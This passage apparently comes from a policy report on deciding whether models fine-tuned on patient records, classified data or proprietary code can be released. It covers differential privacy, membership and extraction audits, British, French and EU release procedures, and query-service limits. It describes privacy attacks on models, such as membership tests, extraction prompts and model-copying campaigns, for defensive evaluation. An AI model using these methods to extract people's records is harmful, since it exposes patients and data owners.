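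Bhujel's medical chat model shows that a model trained with differential privacy can learn a style without gaining knowledge. The private versions, with ε from 1 to 7, predicted doctors' replies much better than the base model did. But on a test of biomedical questions they scored 53% to 55%, no better than the base model's 55%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 64%. The private models answered "yes" to nearly every question. None of the models reproduced any of the 25 planted canaries, so that test can't show how much protection differential privacy added.

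Simpler tasks can lose much less. *Fed-XLM-R* reports that a model that sorts mental-health messages for triage was 88.3% accurate at ε = 1, compared with 92.0% without differential privacy. Such a classifier needs only broad patterns, which may explain why the noise reduces its accuracy so little.

Differential privacy most impairs the learning of new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that didn't exist when its original training data was collected. They asked it to write articles on those products and checked each claim. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The base model, without this fine-tuning, scored 32.9%. The private models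 made false statements in place of the facts they had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out, which is a serious fault in a model meant for a hospital.

In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts that appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them. This does not show that differential privacy protects repeated secrets in larger training runs, because the whole dataset held only about 580 records per pass, and noise disrupts learning more when batches are small. VaultGemma was trained on batches nearly a thousand times the size of that dataset and did learn text that occurs often.

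Clipping and noise limit what a model learns about a rare disease mentioned in only three letters, just as they limit what it learns about a patient's secret. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, warns that the loss of accuracy may fall hardest on underrepresented groups of patients. A hospital should therefore measure accuracy for small groups separately. Larger models tend to keep more of their accuracy at the same ε. These results all come from models with at most eight billion weights, so they may overstate the loss of accuracy for today's largest models.

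### Auditing the implementation

A proof about DP-SGD protects nobody if the program doesn't do what the proof assumes. A programmer might clip the batch's average gradient instead of each record's, for example, and the training would appear to run normally. An audit looks for such errors by attacking the model and working out the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. Rearranging the limit on membership tests gives:

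ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If a test finds 30% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A developer who claimed ε = 2 has made a mistake, unless the difference is due to chance.

The original audits measured these rates by training a model hundreds of times, with and without a chosen record. One-run audits, which date from 2023, need only a single model. The auditor prepares many records, often canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the result of each toss and may skip the doubtful ones. If the training is private with δ = 0, then on average the share of correct guesses can't exceed:

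e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. Suppose an auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right. That would be very unlikely at ε = 1 but ordinary at ε = 2, and the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6.

A one-run audit still requires somebody to control the training data. Cebere and colleagues propose a method for models that are already trained, using some records known to be in the training data and some known to be outside it. Since the records weren't randomly assigned to these groups, the groups may differ in subject or vocabulary. The auditor therefore first trains a separate classifier to distinguish them using only the text. If the classifier labels a record with 99% confidence, a correct guess from the membership test is weak evidence about the model, and the audit usually discards it. The audit keeps most of the correct guesses about records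 that the classifier can't distinguish.

An experiment applied this audit to a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, using artificial text to represent records outside the training set. After 150 passes over the training text, the corrected audit showed enough leakage for a test to identify at least about 5% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without the correction, the figure would have been about 32%, but that isn't a valid lower limit, because differences between real and artificial text can inflate it.

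The method fails when the two groups have too little in common. Cebere and colleagues compared the Enron emails with emails from a spam collection, and a program could separate them almost perfectly without querying any model. The corrected audit then gave a lower limit of zero. This is not evidence that a model trained on the Enron emails is safe, because the audit would give zero however much the model had memorised.

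Other audits understate leakage too. An auditor will get a low estimate of ε from a leaky model if the membership test is weak, or if the outside records closely resemble training records, as successive drafts of a report do. The number of guesses also limits the estimate. An auditor who makes 100 guesses and gets them all right can conclude only that ε is at least 3.5, even if the true value is 50. Newer methods, such as the one in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), aim to improve one-run audits, but no audit can rule out a better attack. An upper limit on ε has to come from the proof, together with evidence that the program clipped every gradient, added the right amount of noise and counted every use of the data.

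## How release decisions combine the evidence

A privacy proof, an audit and a series of failed attacks each cover part of the risk, so someone has to decide whether together they are enough to release a particular model. Britain's secure research environments have published detailed procedures for this decision, because researchers who train a model there on patients' records often want to use it elsewhere.

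### How British research environments check a model

Staff at these environments check every table and chart before it leaves, a process called disclosure control. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that staff examine a frequency table closely because one cell may describe a single person, but release the coefficients of an ordinary regression with few checks because every coefficient depends on everybody's data. A trained model resembles a very large regression but may be less safe to release. It may consist of millions of numbers in a file that nobody can read, and a few of those numbers may fit one unusual patient. Some types of model also contain training records.

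The GRAIMatter project's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (DARE UK, 2022) proposes a procedure for releasing models. The secure environment's staff should discuss the risks with researchers when the researchers first apply. Staff should then set aside part of the data and never give it to the researchers. When the researchers ask to take a model out, staff attack it, using the reserved records as examples that the model can't have trained on. If staff choose those records at random before training, the membership test has the comparison group it needs.

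The environment also keeps a snapshot of the software that produced the model, so an auditor can reproduce the model. The data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data, approves how staff check models. If the safety of a release depends on limiting users' queries, a contract should set out each party's duties, and an outside party should test the limits.

### SACRO-ML and models that store records

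SACRO-ML, a set of free software tools, automates much of this checking. One part examines a model's settings when a researcher trains it. A sample report in its documentation recommends against releasing a decision tree, a model that sorts patients by a series of questions until each patient reaches a "leaf". The researcher had allowed leaves with a single training record, but the recommended minimum is five. If only one patient reached a leaf during training, the model's prediction there is that patient's outcome, so anyone who knows enough about the patient to answer the questions can learn that outcome.

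The other part consists of attacks on the finished model. These are membership tests, including LiRA, and attribute inference, which tries to guess a missing detail of a record, such as a diagnosis, from the record's other details.

Staff do not need to simulate attacks on models that store raw records. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, makes predictions by comparing a new patient with stored ones, so its file contains their data. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) gives two remedies. The researchers can anonymise the training data and remove stored records where possible, or the environment can keep the model and let trusted users query it. For other types of model, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

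A fine-tuned language model normally belongs with those other types, but its folder may also contain a retrieval store or a log with sample text, which staff should treat as raw records. The British tools are better suited to models that work with tables. Ritchie and colleagues exclude large language models from their analysis because they consider such models less suitable for development in these environments. Language models have no setting equivalent to the minimum leaf size, so staff have to rely more on attacks. A dishonest researcher could also hide data in a model's weights, so approval depends partly on trust in the people who trained it.

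### From recommendations to procedures

The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre, which runs one of these environments, describes its procedure in *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. Researchers fill in a form at the start of the project and update it as their plans change. Before release, a technical expert with full access to the model's weights attacks the model. Staff base their decision on the worst result among the attacks, and the centre reserves the right to refuse release. Staff also check the contracts, the researchers' training and how well the data hides patients' identities.

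Moving a model between two projects inside the same environment requires both an exit check and an entry check. For the entry check, staff ask for evidence that the model trained only on data the centre is allowed to hold. An agency could also require both checks at a security boundary, where the owner of the data and the administrator of the receiving network face different risks.

UK LLC, which gives researchers access to linked data from long-running population studies, has a much simpler policy. As of May 2026, no AI model may leave its environment under any circumstances. It expects to revise its AI policy as people come to understand the risks better.

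Two organisations with similar data can therefore give opposite answers. The RELEASE-AI framework may make such decisions more consistent. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a guide for a model's whole life, with six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 statements assigns a task to somebody, such as a researcher, an output checker or the data controller, and labels it as something they must, should or could do. An environment with little money can start with the "musts".

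The framework also sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the severity of a leak. A bed-demand model kept behind a login would score low on both, while the published weights of a model trained at an HIV clinic would score high. The tiers let staff spend their time on the riskiest models. For weights, though, the likelihood of an attack is hard to judge, because it depends on everyone who may hold the file in future and on methods that don't exist yet. Severity is a better guide, since an HIV diagnosis will be just as sensitive in ten years.

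### The French test for anonymity

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a model's owner has to determine which of the two the model is. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data by reasonable means is "insignificant", but gives no numerical threshold.

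The method starts with indicators that a model needs attack tests. The table applies these indicators to the hospital model that assigns diagnosis codes to discharge letters.

| CNIL's indicator | The hospital's coding model |
|---|---|
| The data identifies people precisely | Yes, unless staff removed names and dates |
| The data includes rare or unusual cases | Yes, such as patients with rare diseases |
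| The data contains duplicates | Probably, since letters often copy earlier ones |
| The model is large for the amount of data | Yes |
| The model fits its training data too closely | Staff can measure this on withheld letters |
| Training had no privacy guarantee | Yes, unless they used differential privacy |
| Fine-tuning used personal data | Yes |
| The model can generate text like its training data | Its job is to output codes, but the underlying language model can write letters |
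| Published attacks on similar models succeeded | Yes, including the test on Yale New Haven records |

A single indicator can be enough to require testing, but finding none never proves that testing is unnecessary. This model has so many indicators that its owner can run the attacks without looking for more.

CNIL recommends trying easy attacks before harder ones. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports. Simple prompts extract personal data, but only from the public text used in the original training. The hospital may stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, which saves work but commits it to stricter safeguards. Or it may continue with harder attacks to find out how easily the reports can be extracted.

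A tester can't stop after one attack fails. CNIL warns that resistance to one technique is no evidence of resistance to another. The owner therefore has to try every attack that anyone, authorized to have the model or not, could reasonably use. Contracts that limit access can supplement technical protection but can't replace it.

The analysis can also go out of date. CNIL tells owners to recheck it as attacks improve, and may order a company to retrain or withdraw a model that leaks. An owner who did a thorough analysis may not be at fault if an unforeseeable new attack later succeeds, provided the owner responds properly, but this does little to help a patient whose diagnosis is now public.

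### How small a leak can the test detect?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. EDPB (2026) offers two ways to assess whether data is anonymous. The contextual approach considers what each recipient can do. The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients, so it may treat data as personal even when some recipients could never identify anyone. Comments on the draft closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

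*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) examines what the draft means for trained models. To find out whether an inference depends on a patient's data, the assessor compares models trained with and without the patient's records, which is the comparison that defines counterfactual memorisation. The draft also requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every person in the data. Most attack tests can't establish that, because they combine results from many records.

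Suppose a membership test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 training letters, each from a different patient. If the model exposes no one, the test produces about one false flag on average. It produces four or more only about 2% of the time, so the hospital might raise the alarm at four. If the model instead fully exposes two patients, and the test always catches them, the total reaches four only when there are also two or more false flags. That happens about 26% of the time, so the model still passes about three times in four.

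Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate their methods as laboratories do, on cases where the answer is known. A hospital could train a trial model on data containing invented letters, some of them repeated many times, and count how many the test finds. It would report the smallest leak the test can detect, whether the results tend to be too high or too low, and how uncertain they are. It would also give separate results for the most vulnerable patients and name the events that should trigger a new assessment. The tester should be independent of whoever decides on the release.

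Removing the most exposed patients' records and retraining the model can expose other patients, so a hospital that does this has to run the whole test again. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the tenth of the records most exposed to a membership attack and retrained from scratch. Some records that had been safe were then exposed, probably because they had become the most unusual ones left.

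Owners sometimes argue that a model must be anonymous because its training data was, but this follows only if the model's recipient knows nothing and can do nothing beyond what the owner could. For example, a company might train on a telecom operator's records without having the list that links them to customers. The records may be anonymous for the company, and a model computed from them can't contain more about the customers than they do. But if the company publishes the model, the telecom operator, which has the list, can download it.

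### PANAME

Few companies have the expertise to run these attacks, because most of the code comes from research papers and needs a lot of work before others can use it. In June 2025, French authorities announced a shared testing library in CNIL's *PANAME* (2025). CNIL leads the project and supplies the legal framework. PEReN, a government digital expertise centre, writes most of the software, while the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a research project led by the institute Inria contribute technical knowledge. The partners plan to release all or part of the library as open source.

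In CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the partners invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to test the library, and scheduled a workshop for 13 April. On the application form, applicants state what the library will be able to read from each model, such as its answers, loss or gradients, and whether they can supply comparison models, which the strongest membership tests need. Publication was scheduled for autumn 2026, and the 18-month project ends in December.

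A common library would make results easier to compare and save small organisations work, but someone would still have to decide how low a score must be before the likelihood of extraction is insignificant.

### The standard for wiping disks

Special Publication 800-88, which the standards institute NIST revised in September 2025, is the US agencies' standard for sanitising storage devices. Sanitising a device means making its data infeasible to access for a given level of effort. Of the three methods, clearing defeats ordinary recovery software, purging defeats laboratory techniques, and destroying also leaves the device unusable. The choice depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the device will leave the organisation's control.

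A model's owner has to consider the same two things, but none of the three methods is meant for trained models. An engineer can overwrite a whole disk and still use it, but overwriting a model's weights destroys the model along with the secrets.

The standard does apply to the training computers, whose disks may hold the original reports, old checkpoints and the optimiser state. But wiping those disks doesn't change a copy of the weights that has already left, so a certificate of sanitisation is not evidence about the model. Destroying the key to an encrypted disk, which is one form of purging, could also protect a model on a lost field device, as long as nobody has copied the decrypted weights.

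### Keeping the model and answering queries

An owner who can't show that the weights are safe can keep them and let the recipient send queries. CNIL accepts that using such a system may fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it isn't anonymous. This applies only if no user, even a malicious one, can reach the model or reconstruct it by reasonable means. The owner must also run attack tests on the complete system in every case, whereas some models may not need them.

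The owner can restrict who has access, change or shorten the answers, log the queries and shut the service down. But Brännvall and colleagues point out that attackers can keep the answers they already have and analyse them later with better methods, and that membership attacks can succeed even if the system returns only a label, such as a diagnosis code, without probabilities.

It is also easy to overestimate how much protection query limits give. Suppose a certain prompt produces a secret passage once in 100,000 attempts, and each account may send 1,000 queries a day. An attacker who uses the whole allowance on that prompt has a 1% chance of success on the first day and about a 97% chance within a year. The owner should therefore limit the total number of queries over the whole period of access. An attacker may also open more accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite a provider's report that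 campaigns to copy its models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

Filters work best when only a few answers are permitted. If a system may return only codes from a fixed list, the filter can block everything else, including patients' names.

### The classified model

An agency might want to put one of the models from the Pentagon's plan, trained on classified data, on an unclassified network. The recipients would have the weights, and so would any foreign intelligence service that stole them. The facts the model retains matter most here, because a single leaked departure time could get people killed.

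The agency should roll back to a checkpoint from before the classified training, with signed hashes and complete data records as its evidence. No combination of failed attacks is enough to justify release, and adding enough noise to hide a whole operation would probably make the model useless. Tests are still worthwhile, because one codename in the output would show that the records are wrong. Somebody should also ask the rebuilt model what its permitted data reveals in combination, since facts that are individually permitted can be secret when put together.

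More likely, the model stays on a classified network and serves people with different clearances. They can only send queries, which the agency can log. But filters can't reliably catch secrets, so the agency should follow the inheritance rule, using a separate adapter for each compartment to make this practical.

Under the executive order on classification, the power to downgrade information belongs to the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority to declassify. The company that trained the model and the engineers who tested it therefore can't approve its release. If the reports came from several agencies, officials from each would probably have to agree. There is no public rule on how to classify weights, so the officials who approve the release should record which evidence they relied on.

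### The hospital's coding model

The second hospital wants the weights of the coding model so that its own patients' letters never leave the building. It has no reason to attack the model, but it is in a good position to do so. Because patients move between hospitals, the second hospital may already hold copies of some training letters, which is what a membership test requires. Sweden's data protection authority considered a similar situation in 2022, when two healthcare providers planned to train a model together without exchanging records. Brännvall and colleagues report that the authority could not rule out that each provider would gain access to the other's personal data through the shared model.

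Whether the model reveals membership or personal facts matters most to the release decision. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that revealing membership is usually less serious than revealing an identity or a diagnosis, unless everyone in the dataset shares a sensitive condition. The second hospital may already know who has been a patient at the first, but a specialist clinic would have to apply a much stricter standard.

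The best evidence for releasing the weights would be differential privacy with each patient as the unit, an audit of the training program, and a validated membership test on withheld patients. An extraction test should also find no personal details that the base model couldn't have guessed. But differential privacy can reduce accuracy, which fell sharply in Dufour and Duncan's experiment with private coding models. Medical results from Niu and colleagues suggest that a model trained without differential privacy might fail the membership test.

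If the model fails, the hospitals can still treat the weights as personal data and share them under the GDPR, with a legal basis, a contract and proper security. The second hospital may then use the model but not publish it. Alternatively, the first hospital can keep the model and return only diagnosis codes. This is one of the safest kinds of query service, but the second hospital would have to send out its letters, perhaps with the names removed. Sharing the weights as personal data is probably better for most hospitals, because it keeps both sets of letters where they are and doesn't depend on a claim of anonymity that a new attack could disprove.

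The environment's staff run the tests and can refuse the release, but the first hospital signs it as the controller of the patients' data. CNIL expects the file to include any advice from that hospital's data protection officer. The second hospital has to accept its own duties before it receives the weights.

### The company's code model

The software company can reduce one of its risks without changing the model. Before a partner gets access, it should replace every password and key that ever appeared in the repositories. After that, it doesn't matter whether the model can reproduce the old ones. A hospital or an intelligence agency can't do the same, because it can't replace a patient's diagnosis or the details of a past operation.

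The algorithms are harder to protect because searching for copied text isn't enough. The company should question the fine-tuned model about each valuable algorithm and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the relevant repositories. If the fine-tuned model's answers reveal more about the algorithm, the company can train a separate version for the partner without those repositories. That is also the only version whose weights the company can hand over with much confidence.

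Under the inheritance rule, a subsidiary can have the full model if its programmers are already allowed to read all the repositories. It must not pass the weights on to contractors who lack the same permission.

For everyone else, the company can offer the model as a service. Unlike most owners, it can compare each answer with its own source code and block long matches before the user sees them. The filter will miss a rewritten algorithm, so the repositories with the most valuable algorithms should stay out of this version too. The company should count queries per partner rather than per programmer's account.

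No regulator sets a threshold for trade secrets, so the company decides how much risk to take. The executive who would answer for the loss of an algorithm should approve the release, rather than the team that built the model and wants people to use it. If the repositories contain customers' names or code, the customers' contracts may also require their consent. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that gave away the weights after a few failed extraction attempts might find it hard to argue that it had taken such steps.
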